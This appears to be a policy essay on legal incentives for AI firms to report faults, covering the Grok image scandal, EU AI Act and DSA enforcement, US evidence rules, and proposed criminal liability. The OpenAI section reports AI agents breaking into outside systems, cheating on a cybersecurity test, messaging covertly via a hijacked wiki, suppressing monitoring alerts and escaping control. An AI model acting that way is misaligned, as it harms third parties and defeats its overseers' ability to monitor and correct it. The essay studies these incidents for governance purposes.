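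The European Commission's investigation concerns the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle blames the missing safeguards on a desire for speed, edginess and market value, not on fear of liability, though the gaps in the reports resemble a company choosing not to look for faults. The Commission had fined X €120 million under the same law in December 2025, according to Infokava's *EU accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users*. That fine was for other breaches, and it didn't prevent the scandal that began later that month.

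Investigating judges in Paris took over the case in May. Prosecutors asked them to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, a step that comes before any trial, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (Noude, 2026) reports that in late August the head of the prosecutors' cybercrime section was still calling for Musk to be placed under formal investigation.

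On November 23, Virginia and Oregon became the first US states to sue over the images. California was investigating but had not yet sued. The two states are suing SpaceX, which bought xAI in February, for penalties and court orders to stop further violations. SpaceX also faces more than a dozen private lawsuits over Grok, and has sued at least two people it accuses of using Grok to make child abuse material.

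### Why one authority's leniency may not be enough

Simultaneous proceedings would matter more if the fault were hidden. In the earlier example, a safe harbour made reporting slightly cheaper than silence, at 44 instead of 45. Suppose two other authorities could each fine the operator 100 for the same fault and would certainly learn of it once the operator reported to the first. Reporting would then cost 244, while silence would cost 0.3 × 350 = 105 if all three authorities were equally likely to find out and only one charged a delay penalty. The first authority's leniency would no longer persuade the operator to report.

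This risk is realistic because the Paris prosecutors said they were sharing information with prosecutors in other countries. A regulator that wants candid answers therefore needs to know what other authorities will do with them, and may need those authorities' agreement before it promises leniency.

### The European Union's ban

The Grok scandal helped bring about a new ban on non-consensual AI-generated nudes in the EU's AI Act. The European Parliament approved the change on June 16 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The ban has applied since December 2. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover.

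The ban covers AI systems that generate child abuse material, or realistic images, video or audio that expose an identifiable person's intimate parts or show them in sexual activity without their explicit consent. The text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), bars providers from releasing a system intended for this purpose. It also bars them from releasing one that foreseeably and repeatedly produces such material, unless the system has reasonable safeguards to prevent this and to correct observed or reported misuse. Users break the ban only if they deliberately use a system to make such material.

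Whether a provider has broken the ban therefore depends partly on whether it corrects faults. If someone finds a new way round good safeguards, the provider can admit it and close the gap without being in breach. In April, AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) had argued for protecting providers who take proper precautions and corrective measures. But a provider that releases a system without adequate safeguards is in breach from the start, so it has no comparable reason under the ban to admit the fault later.

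The explanatory part of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) addresses several problems that the Grok case raised:

- Legitimate safety testing for child abuse material can be exempt where national law allows it. Without this, a developer might avoid checking its own system for fear of committing a crime.
- Authorities may use information they gathered under the AI Act to enforce the Digital Services Act, or the reverse, only if the company agrees.
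- They should take account of fines already imposed for the same conduct, so that the total stays proportionate.
- Countries can still prosecute the conduct as a crime, but must respect the rule against punishing someone twice for the same offence.

The restriction on sharing information should make companies a little more willing to talk, but it covers only those two laws and would not reassure a manager worried about prosecution in France.

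The ban also does not cover realistic pictures of partly dressed people if their intimate parts are not exposed, so many of the bikini images would fall outside it. X's own January restrictions went further on such images.

Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed a new rule more than enforcement of the old ones, and the ban's first days give this doubt some support. On December 3, nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). A large fine may worry a company like SpaceX but is less of a threat to a small website with few assets in Europe. The Commission has also asked Apple, Google and Meta what they are doing to keep such apps off their services. Those companies can cut off an app's supply of new users even if its operator ignores the ban.

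## OpenAI in 2026: reporting incidents while under criminal investigation

Grok's images were public, so X gained little by staying silent about them. In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into other organisations' computers during internal training and tests. The victims often couldn't tell whose agents they were, so OpenAI had more opportunity to keep quiet. By then Florida had opened a criminal investigation of the company over ChatGPT. If fear of punishment makes AI companies hide faults, it could well have made OpenAI hide these break-ins.

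### Florida's investigation and lawsuit

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six others at Florida State University. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, began investigating OpenAI a year later, and on April 21, 2026, he announced that the investigation had become criminal. According to CBS News' *Florida opens criminal investigation into OpenAI*, he said ChatGPT had given the suspect "significant advice" about guns, and that if a person had given it, "we would be charging them with murder". His office subpoenaed the company's policies on users who threaten violence. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had only given factual answers that anyone could find online, and that it had passed the suspect's account to the police. The suspect has pleaded not guilty.

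On June 1 Uthmeier also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a state court. Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* reports that the claims include negligence, defective design and public nuisance, and that Florida is seeking up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. A New Mexico jury found 75,000 violations in a similar case against Meta. Penalties for that many violations would total $750 million at Florida's maximum. *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that OpenAI moved the case to a federal court in July, which Florida called a delaying tactic, and that a federal judge sent it back in September.

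On September 8, Uthmeier called for criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots take part in crimes. On September 28, he asked the state court to stop OpenAI from developing any new model without independent safeguards and approval, and from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida (WLRN, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, 2026). No ruling had been reported by early December.

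Three days before the motion, OpenAI had announced that it was pausing training of its most capable models. It did so because of its agents' behaviour, which had nothing to do with the shooting. OpenAI can resume training once it is confident in its own safeguards, whereas the order sought in the motion would require an outsider to agree.

### Four incidents and who heard about them

In spring 2026 OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and wrote about 18,000 posts in two months, mostly to pass messages to one another. In May they flooded RubyGems, a public registry of code for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. RubyGems had to suspend new sign-ups for several days. In June an agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible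 for Australia's public health insurance. It read some non-public files but apparently no patient records. In July hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test.

| Incident | Date in 2026 | When OpenAI told the victim | How the public learned | Report to the EU's AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German wiki | Spring | Unclear | Reuters reported it in early September, and OpenAI confirmed it on September 5 | Yes, on an undisclosed date |
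| RubyGems | From May 11 | Not before September 11, according to researchers | Researchers reported it on September 11, and OpenAI confirmed it that day | No |
| Australian portal | June 18 | September 10 | Australia's prime minister announced it in late September | OpenAI hasn't said |
| Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21 | Yes |

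OpenAI admitted the Hugging Face attack soon after discovering it. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the company detected suspicious activity on July 19, connected it to the attack the next day and told Hugging Face. It went public on July 21.

OpenAI took much longer to report the breach of the Australian portal. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* counts 84 days between the breach and the notification. OpenAI took about 55 of those days to discover the breach, which it found only in August while reviewing billions of past runs, and about 29 more to report it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12. The company then emailed an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed the message for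 almost 36 hours. OpenAI said it had spent the time before the notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

OpenAI could stop its own agents without telling anyone. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it began halting the test runs on July 19, the day it detected the activity, then isolated the model mainly responsible and delayed its largest training runs. But only the victims could repair the weaknesses in their own systems, and they had to know about them first. Services Australia could do nothing about its portal during the four weeks OpenAI spent checking the facts. Willison (2026) points out in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* that the RubyGems flaw agents had tried to exploit in May remained unpatched for more than two months.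 Late reporting can therefore delay the fix when an AI system damages another organization's system, even if the operator shuts its own down immediately.

### Fear, ignorance or unclear duties

Florida's criminal investigation was open both when OpenAI disclosed one incident and when it didn't disclose others, so the investigation can't by itself explain the difference. It concerned conversations with ChatGPT, and no published document shows anyone at OpenAI withholding an incident because of it.

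A broader fear of the consequences fits the pattern better. Hugging Face had announced the break-in three days before OpenAI detected its agents' activity, and would probably have traced it to OpenAI eventually. In the earlier model, *p* was high, so OpenAI had little to gain from silence. The wiki was dormant and RubyGems didn't know who had attacked it, so *p* was low in those cases, and OpenAI confirmed both incidents only after outsiders exposed them. But a company worried purely about embarrassment would have behaved the same way, and the Hugging Face attack was also the most serious, which is a good reason to report it first.

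*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the research organisation Institute for Law and AI, suggests that uncertainty about what the Act requires may also be at least part of the reason OpenAI didn't report the RubyGems incident. The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, but its definition of a serious incident was written with finished products in mind and may not cover a break-in that causes no physical damage. It is also unclear how far the duty extends to models that a company uses only internally.

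This explanation is plausible but incomplete. On the narrowest reading, OpenAI didn't have to report the Hugging Face attack either, but it did. One relevant difference is that the attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public that July, as well as the internal model. The wiki incident is harder to explain. TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that it didn't clearly fit the EU code of practice's categories of security breach or serious harm, yet OpenAI eventually reported it too. The European Commission won't say whether the report came before or after the press coverage. Unclear duties gave OpenAI a choice, but they don't explain how it chose. They also don't explain why nobody told RubyGems, since a company can warn a victim even when the law doesn't require a report to Brussels.

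Willison thinks either OpenAI still couldn't identify the RubyGems attack in its own records after the later incidents, or it knew and decided not to tell the maintainers. Some evidence supports the first explanation. OpenAI admits that an internal team had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but that the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand this. General Motors' engineers were similarly unaware of what their colleagues had found.

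OpenAI also delayed reporting some incidents it knew about. Its leadership knew about the wiki for weeks before saying anything, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, which cites Reuters. Outlook India's *Australia Says OpenAI Agent Hacked Government Health Portal, Accessed Health Data Files* also distinguishes incidents that OpenAI detected late from those it initially chose not to disclose. The company most likely held back because it had no clear duty to report, little chance of being found out and no obvious penalty for waiting. It may also have worried about prosecution, but the public evidence doesn't show that it did.

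### The gaps in California's reporting law

American law would have done less than European law to force a disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office. LawAI finds that most of its definition depends on harm that has already happened:

- The theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control over a model, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury.
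- Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only if there are 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.
- A model that deceives its developer to escape control counts only if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, which the developer has to judge for itself.

An agent that escapes from a test and hacks another company may therefore fall outside the law. The law also covers only models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and it is unclear from public information whether the internal model behind the Hugging Face attack exceeded that threshold.

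The reports that do arrive may contain little detail. A developer has to give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a short description. The emergency services office can't use SB 53 to demand a technical investigation or a follow-up report. SB 53 also doesn't authorise the office to pass a report on to other developers whose systems might have the same fault, so a report may not lead to fixes in those systems.

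Large developers must also send the office quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But the summaries have to cover only the assessments a developer chooses to carry out, so it can limit what the state learns by investigating less. Pfaff and Sanchirico described the same problem for polluters.

California's governor has ordered officials to recommend amendments, including a definition that covers incidents like the Hugging Face attack. LawAI proposes making certain events reportable as soon as they happen, even if no one is hurt. These would include an autonomous cyberattack by a model and a model's escape from its developer's controls. The proposal would also require developers to have reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, keep the evidence for five years and report near misses, and it would let the state compel records and testimony.

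Clearer duties of this kind would give the state a firmer basis for punishing delay. But an operator that reports to an agency with power to compel testimony will want to know what prosecutors can do with its answers. LawAI raises the idea of an aviation-style safe harbour when discussing European law. A safe harbour would be at least as useful in California, where the attorney general can receive the reports and is already suing OpenAI.

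### When a disclosure becomes an exhibit

Florida's September motion relied partly on OpenAI's disclosures about its agents and on Altman's calls for the industry to slow down, according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*. Attorney General Uthmeier told the company he was answering its "cry for help".

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. He wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from those practices. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that his complaint cites OpenAI's October admission that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. His office also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing.

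The number of incidents partly reflects how thoroughly OpenAI searched for them. A rival that never reviewed its old test runs would have far fewer incidents for a prosecutor to cite, even if its agents had behaved just as badly. OpenAI complains that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has found.

OpenAI has so far kept publishing disclosures despite being quoted in court filings. It made the October admission after Florida had already used its earlier disclosures against it. But it seems to have been less open with investigators than in statements it worded itself. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, the complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office,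 and no court has tested the accusation.

### Repairs as evidence under Rule 407

Several American legal rules affect how much an operator risks by fixing a fault or explaining it. The most relevant to repairs is Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. If someone responds to an injury with a measure that would have made it less likely, the other side can't use that measure to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a defective product or the need for a warning. For example, if a company patches its chatbot after an injury, a plaintiff shouldn't be able to use the patch to prove that the earlier version was defective.

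Rule 407 still allows the other side to use a patch to contradict a witness, or to prove that a precaution was feasible if the company denies it. The rule also limits only what a party can use at trial, so it doesn't stop a prosecutor from demanding the patch and its history during an investigation.

The rule also protects only measures taken after the injury in question. Suppose a chatbot injures one user in March, the developer releases a patch in April, and a second user who is still running the old version is injured in May. The first user can't use the patch to prove fault, but the second can, because the patch came before the second injury. This gap in protection is wider for software than for a single broken staircase, because a faulty AI system may injure many people in succession.

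Many courts also exclude evidence of a software patch but admit the investigation report explaining what was wrong with the old version. This makes it legally safer to patch quietly than to patch and explain the fault candidly.

Florida and California both brought their cases in state court, where each state's own version of the rule applies. Florida's version closely resembles the federal one. California's is narrower, because the state's supreme court held in 1974 that the rule doesn't protect manufacturers from strict product liability claims, in which the injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness.

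### Preserving evidence, staying silent and calling the lawyers

A company that expects a lawsuit has to preserve relevant evidence. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, if the company loses electronic records because it failed to take reasonable steps to keep them, a judge can order measures to make up for the loss. If it destroyed them to keep the other side from using them, the judge can tell the jury to assume the records were unfavorable to the company, or can rule against the company without a trial. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

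A fix can destroy evidence by accident. In early July, before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI rebuilt an internal server that its agents had been misusing, which also wiped the messages they had left there. The company says the staff responding didn't yet understand what the messages meant. A stricter duty to preserve evidence might have made them copy the server first. Copying it would normally have taken hours or days, and the copy might have helped them understand the problem before the agents found another way to communicate. Preserving evidence is therefore seldom a reason to leave a software fault in place, but it does mean storing a dangerous model securely when deleting it might be safer.

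The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution lets individuals, but not companies, refuse to give testimony that might incriminate them. The Supreme Court held in *Braswell v. United States* (1988) that an employee who holds a company's records must hand them over even if they incriminate him. Prosecutors can therefore obtain an AI developer's test logs, but the engineer who ran the tests may refuse to explain them.

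This slows the search for a cause more than it slows an urgent shutdown, since an engineer can switch off a system without saying anything. The delay matters when the right repair depends on what people saw and did, as it did after the Bellingham pipeline fire. Prosecutors can compel testimony by promising not to use it, or anything it leads them to, against the witness. But they may be reluctant to do so early, before they know whom they want to charge.

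Lawyers often take charge of an internal investigation because their conversations with employees can then stay confidential. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). The protection covers the conversations but not the underlying facts, and it belongs to the company. If the company later gives its lawyers' notes to prosecutors in exchange for leniency, the employees can't object, so they have a reason to be guarded even with their employer's lawyers.

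Routing everything through lawyers can delay a repair if engineers pause their work, as General Motors' investigator did, or avoid writing down what they find. OpenAI moved faster while under investigation, publishing its technical report 38 days after detecting the activity. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation of the agents' behaviour the same day.

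### The case for making it a crime

Supporters of new criminal laws point out that nobody seems likely to face punishment for what OpenAI's agents did. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, argues that a person who had done the same would have committed a series of crimes, but that an AI system isn't a legal person and has no guilty mind to prove. Hugging Face didn't sue, and instead formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage, which Slabe considers rational for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry.

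He accepts that civil claims have a role, but says that damages only move money between two parties. A conviction publicly condemns the conduct. It can also support remedial measures, such as an order to withdraw a model or probation that requires the company to build a proper compliance programme.

Slabe proposes an offence that a company commits if it developed and deployed an AI system that caused harm above a threshold set by law. Internal use counts as deployment. The company has a defence if it proves that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the harm.

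He takes this structure from the British offence of failing to prevent fraud, created in 2023. A large organisation commits that offence if someone acting for it commits fraud for its benefit, unless it proves it had reasonable procedures to prevent the fraud. American law has partial precedents, including the crime of wilfully failing to maintain an adequate programme against money laundering, which was part of TD Bank's guilty plea in 2024.

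The defence is meant to protect careful developers. Slabe rejects strict criminal liability because convicting a company that had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction carries and deter useful work. He also rejects a proposal by the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis to treat an AI system's conduct as its company's own, partly because the company's guilt would then not depend on the quality of its safeguards. He expects few convictions and hopes mainly to change how companies behave.

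LawAI sees a plausible but difficult argument that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, already covers some of these incidents. It wants Congress to extend the law to developers who recklessly cause break-ins through their AI agents. Recklessness is a higher standard of fault than Slabe's, so more developers could admit an ordinary mistake without confessing to a crime.

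The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes much further. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, with up to 20 years in prison for violations. Its supporters want to prevent such systems from existing, so they have less reason than Slabe to distinguish between careful and careless developers.

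### What happens to a developer that reports and shuts down

Slabe's offence gives developers a reason to take precautions and, because they have to prove they took them, to keep good records. A quick shutdown could also help a developer by keeping the harm below the threshold.

But the defence, as he describes it, depends on what the company did to prevent the harm. Reporting the incident and shutting the system down afterwards wouldn't prevent a conviction if the earlier precautions were inadequate. OpenAI disclosed that its monitoring hadn't covered the tests in question, and that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Other developers can learn a great deal from that admission, but under Slabe's offence a prosecutor could use it to argue that OpenAI had failed to take a reasonable precaution.

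A ban on particular kinds of system could also discourage testing, which may be the only way for a developer to find out that its model has a forbidden trait. Unless the law exempts developers that promptly report the result and shut the model down, a test that finds the trait produces evidence of a crime that could send the developer's managers to prison for decades.

Congress or the British Parliament could fix Slabe's offence without weakening its main incentive. A company that reported within a few days, warned the victims and stopped the system could face a civil fine instead of a conviction, unless its managers had known of the danger beforehand. The offence would still apply in full to a developer that discovered a break-in and told nobody. Managers would need the same protection as the company.

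## The European Union's AI Act: correction, recall and fines

Slabe's proposed offence deals mainly with punishment. The European Union's AI Act combines fines with a duty to correct dangerous systems and a power to recall them, so a company deciding whether to admit a fault has to weigh all three.

The Act has separate rules for models and systems. A model is the trained component, such as GPT-6, and a system is a product that uses a model. National authorities supervise most systems. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Under the Act, a *provider* is a company that develops a system or model and puts it on the market.

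### A dangerous high-risk system

The Act lists software that ranks emergency calls by urgency as high-risk. Suppose one such system starts giving low priority to callers with stroke symptoms.

*Article 20*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires a provider with "reason to consider" that its system breaks the rules to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it immediately. The provider must also inform distributors and the organisations using the system. If the fault endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the causes at once and tell the authority.

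This duty starts earlier than the one General Motors faced, because a bad test result can give a provider reason to suspect a fault before any committee has declared one. The provider doesn't have to tell the authority about a breach that doesn't endanger anyone, so it can correct a missing label, for example, without inviting a fine.

If a caller dies, the provider must also report a serious incident. The European Commission's *Article 73* allows up to 15 days for most incidents, 10 for a death, and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach affecting people in several countries. The deadline runs from when the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident. A provider that doesn't yet understand what happened can send an incomplete report and finish it later.

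The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. Under the EU's general product rules, these include withdrawing or recalling a product when nothing else would remove a serious risk. The authority should therefore act within 17 days after the provider learns of a death, or within 22 days if the caller survives with serious injuries. The longer period equals the time California took to suspend Cruise's permit.

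A provider could still dispute when the time limit for reporting began. Harm counts as a serious incident only if the system directly or indirectly led to it, so a provider might know that a caller had died without knowing that its software was involved. General Motors' engineers were in that position for years. The Act partly addresses this by requiring providers to report a death as soon as they suspect a link.

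An authority can also act without a report. Under the European Commission's *Article 79*, it evaluates a system that seems to present a risk. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority orders the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the provider doesn't do enough, the authority can provisionally restrict, withdraw or recall the system. Other member states and the Commission then have three months to object to the measure, or 30 days if the Act prohibits that kind of system. If none of them objects, the measure counts as justified.

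The evaluation has no deadline and may well be the slowest part. In Tesla's 2023 recall, a limit of 15 working days would have applied only to delivering the fix, which was already quick, and not to the long investigation before it.

A system can meet every requirement and still be dangerous. Article 82 lets the authority order a correction in that case too, although the provider may have done nothing to deserve a fine.

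### What the Commission can do about a model

For general-purpose models, the Commission usually starts by requesting information, which *Article 91* obliges providers to supply. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, explains that the Commission can then evaluate the model under Article 92, either by testing it directly or by having others do so. Finally, the European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores such a request can face a fine.

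The Commission can request risk-reducing measures only after an evaluation has raised serious concern about large-scale harm. Article 93 does not require this for a restriction or recall, so the Commission could apparently act faster in an emergency. But the article sets no deadline for the provider to comply.

A provider can avoid a formal request by negotiating. If the provider of one of the most powerful models offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. These commitments don't seem to rule out a fine, since Article 101 requires the Commission to take them into account when it sets one. OpenAI made a similar deal with the Italian data protection authority in 2023 and was later fined anyway.

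Amendments that the European Union adopted in July 2026 also put the AI Office in charge of many systems, such as ChatGPT, whose provider also makes the underlying model, and of systems that form part of very large online platforms. The EU should therefore avoid the gap in Ofcom's powers, which allowed it to investigate X but not xAI. The AI Office can order a correction separately from any fine, or combine the two in one decision. It can also accept binding commitments from a company, and reopen the case if the company breaks them or gave incomplete information to get them accepted.

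Dividing responsibility in this way may delay action. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that AI agents make the division of responsibilities between national authorities and the AI Office less clear, which could hinder timely intervention. Under the amendments, for example, a national authority that suspects a violation by a system under the AI Office's control has to ask the AI Office to act. The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will.

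### Fines with and without a prior order

Under the Act, an authority can fine a provider for the original fault even if the provider corrects it before receiving an order, so the Act is not an order-first law. The main maximum fines are each the higher of a fixed sum and a share of worldwide annual turnover. The table lists them, with the amounts for a company with a turnover of €2 billion.

| Violation | Does the authority have to make an order or request first? | Maximum fine | With a turnover of €2 billion |
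|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying or using a prohibited system, such as one for making sexualised images of people without consent | No | €35 million or 7% | €140 million |
| Breaching the main duties for high-risk systems, including the duty to correct them | No | €15 million or 3% | €60 million |
| Breaching the duties for general-purpose models, including incident reporting | No | €15 million or 3% | €60 million |
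| Refusing the Commission information about a model, access to it, or a measure under article 93 | Yes | €15 million or 3% | €60 million |
| Giving an authority misleading information about a system | Usually, because the information answers a request | €7.5 million or 1% | €20 million |

Model providers can be fined only if they breach the Act intentionally or negligently, according to Mondaq. A careful developer therefore has little reason to fear a fine for admitting that its model has proved dangerous for reasons it couldn't have foreseen.

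The penalties for failing to report problems are slightly uneven. Article 99's list of duties that carry the €15 million or 3% fine includes correcting a system and warning the authority of a danger, but not filing the incident reports that article 73 requires. Where a national authority is in charge, the penalty for a missing report may therefore depend on national law. For systems under the AI Office, the 2026 amendments allow a fine for breaching any applicable provision.

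They also let the AI Office charge a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day that it fails to obey an order. For the company in the table, that is up to about €274,000 a day. At that rate, the total would exceed the cost of a €5 million fix on the nineteenth day and match the largest fine for a high-risk breach after 219 days.

This penalty is purely for delay, but a company can still gain by leaving a dangerous system running if the system earns more than €274,000 a day in profit. A company's most important product might well earn that much, and the regulator would then have to withdraw the product itself.

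Article 99 caps fines for small companies at the lower of the fixed sum and the percentage, so a start-up with a turnover of €10 million risks at most €300,000 for breaching the rules on high-risk systems. Article 101, which covers models, has no such rule. The Commission could in theory fine a model developer of the same size €15 million, more than its annual turnover, although fines must be proportionate.

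### What self-reporting is worth

Authorities must consider several factors when setting a fine under article 99, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. These include whether the company reported the breach to the authority, how far it cooperated in correcting it, whether it acted intentionally or negligently, and what it did to reduce the harm. Prompt correction can therefore lower the fine, but the Act doesn't say by how much.

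Suppose the company with a turnover of €2 billion discovers a fault that would cost €5 million to fix. If it stays silent, it expects a 30% chance that the authority will find out and impose the maximum fine of €60 million. Silence then costs €18 million on average. Reporting and fixing the fault is cheaper only if the fine is below €13 million, less than a quarter of the maximum, so halving the fine wouldn't be enough.

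An authority can set a fine that low, but the company can't count on it. By contrast, an American polluter that meets all nine conditions of the Environmental Protection Agency's policy knows it will pay no punitive fine. National authorities could remove much of this uncertainty by publishing the discounts they intend to give. Raising the chance of discovery would also help. If it rose to 80%, silence would cost €48 million, and the company would report the fault as long as it expected a fine below €43 million.

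### Patching without destroying the evidence

After a serious incident, a provider must investigate and take corrective action without delay. But article 73(6) requires it to inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. Overwriting the faulty emergency-call software with a corrected version, for example, might make it impossible to find out why the software misjudged strokes.

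This rule could delay a patch if engineers think they need permission, or if the company's lawyers want to refine the first report before anyone changes the software. Any delay should be short, because the provider only has to inform the authority, not wait for approval. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, also describes the Commission's draft guidance as banning such changes without informing the authorities.

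The provider can send an incomplete report within hours, say that it is about to install a patch, and keep a copy of the faulty version with its logs. It can also switch the system off, which stops the danger and usually preserves the evidence. A system that keeps learning from its users is harder to preserve because it may change while the provider is drafting the notice, so its operator should copy it regularly, before anything goes wrong.

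On a strict reading, the rule covers only investigations that alter the system, not every emergency repair. The Commission could usefully confirm that a provider may patch an immediate danger and notify the authority at the same time. Otherwise, software that misjudges strokes could stay in use over a weekend because nobody was available to notify the authority.

The rule makes it riskier for a provider to patch a system without reporting the incident, because the provider might then have interfered with the evidence as well as failed to report. To avoid making inaction the safer choice, authorities can use article 99 to reduce the fine in light of the repair, even when the provider should have reported the incident.

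### Answering questions that could incriminate

EU law gives companies a limited right not to incriminate themselves. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), the Commission was investigating a suspected cartel in the plastics industry and demanded answers from a French chemical company. The Court of Justice held that a company must hand over documents and facts even if they help prove a violation. But the Commission can't force it to give answers that amount to admitting one, because the Commission has to prove the violation.

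The same principle would probably apply to questions under the AI Act. The Commission could demand a developer's test logs and ask when its staff first saw a fault, but could not make the developer admit that it had negligently broken the law. This gives little protection to a company that reported late, because the Commission could still ask when it learned of the danger, and that date is often the most damaging fact.

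Individuals have a stronger right to silence. In *DB v Consob* (2021), Italy's financial markets regulator had fined a man €50,000 for failing to cooperate with an insider dealing investigation, after he repeatedly postponed a hearing and then declined to answer questions. The Court held that a person may stay silent if the answers could expose them to criminal liability, or to administrative penalties severe enough to count as criminal. The right doesn't excuse refusing to attend a hearing or using delaying tactics.

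AI Office inspectors can ask a company's staff for explanations on the spot. An Italian engineer who had left out a required safeguard might refuse, because she could be prosecuted under Italy's new article 437-bis. Her employer could still face daily penalties until it gave complete answers. The Act doesn't settle what happens if only she knows the answers. As in American law, regulators can obtain records more easily than explanations, but they can order a shutdown without either.

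The 2026 amendments offer some reassurance because they allow information that the AI Office collects under its new powers over systems to be used only for the Act's purposes. But LawAI points out that the Act lets European regulators share information about incidents with American regulators. A developer facing lawsuits from American states may hesitate to give European regulators a frank account if it can't tell who will see it.

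### What counts as a serious incident

The Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, quotes the definition, which covers four kinds of harm:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
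- serious harm to property or the environment

OpenAI's incidents showed that this definition of a serious incident fits models badly. Lawmakers added the rules for models only after ChatGPT appeared, and never adapted the definition to them. According to LawAI, it is unclear whether break-ins count because the definition uses the word "property", which seems to mean physical objects. DLA Piper notes that industry has also criticised the definition's vague terms. The European Commission's draft guidance (2025) on reporting serious incidents doesn't help, because it covers only high-risk systems.

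The Commission has tried to fill the gap with two documents that do not bind the courts. Its guidelines on models treat serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, including cyberattacks and cases in which a model copies its own weights out. The code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, does the same and gives them five days to report such a breach. Under that deadline, OpenAI could not have spent four weeks checking the facts of the Australian break-in before first reporting it. It remains unclear whether near misses count.

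According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission states in its reporting template that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The code of practice contains a similar statement. A regulator therefore cannot treat the report itself as a confession, but the facts in it may still lead to an investigation and a fine. In the earlier model, these statements do little to reduce *q*, the chance that an open fix leads to a fine, or *F*, the fine itself.

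LawAI suggests a full safe harbour like aviation's, as well as a milder version that would need only new guidance. Under the milder version, the AI Office would promise to treat providers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and to monitor rather than punish them.

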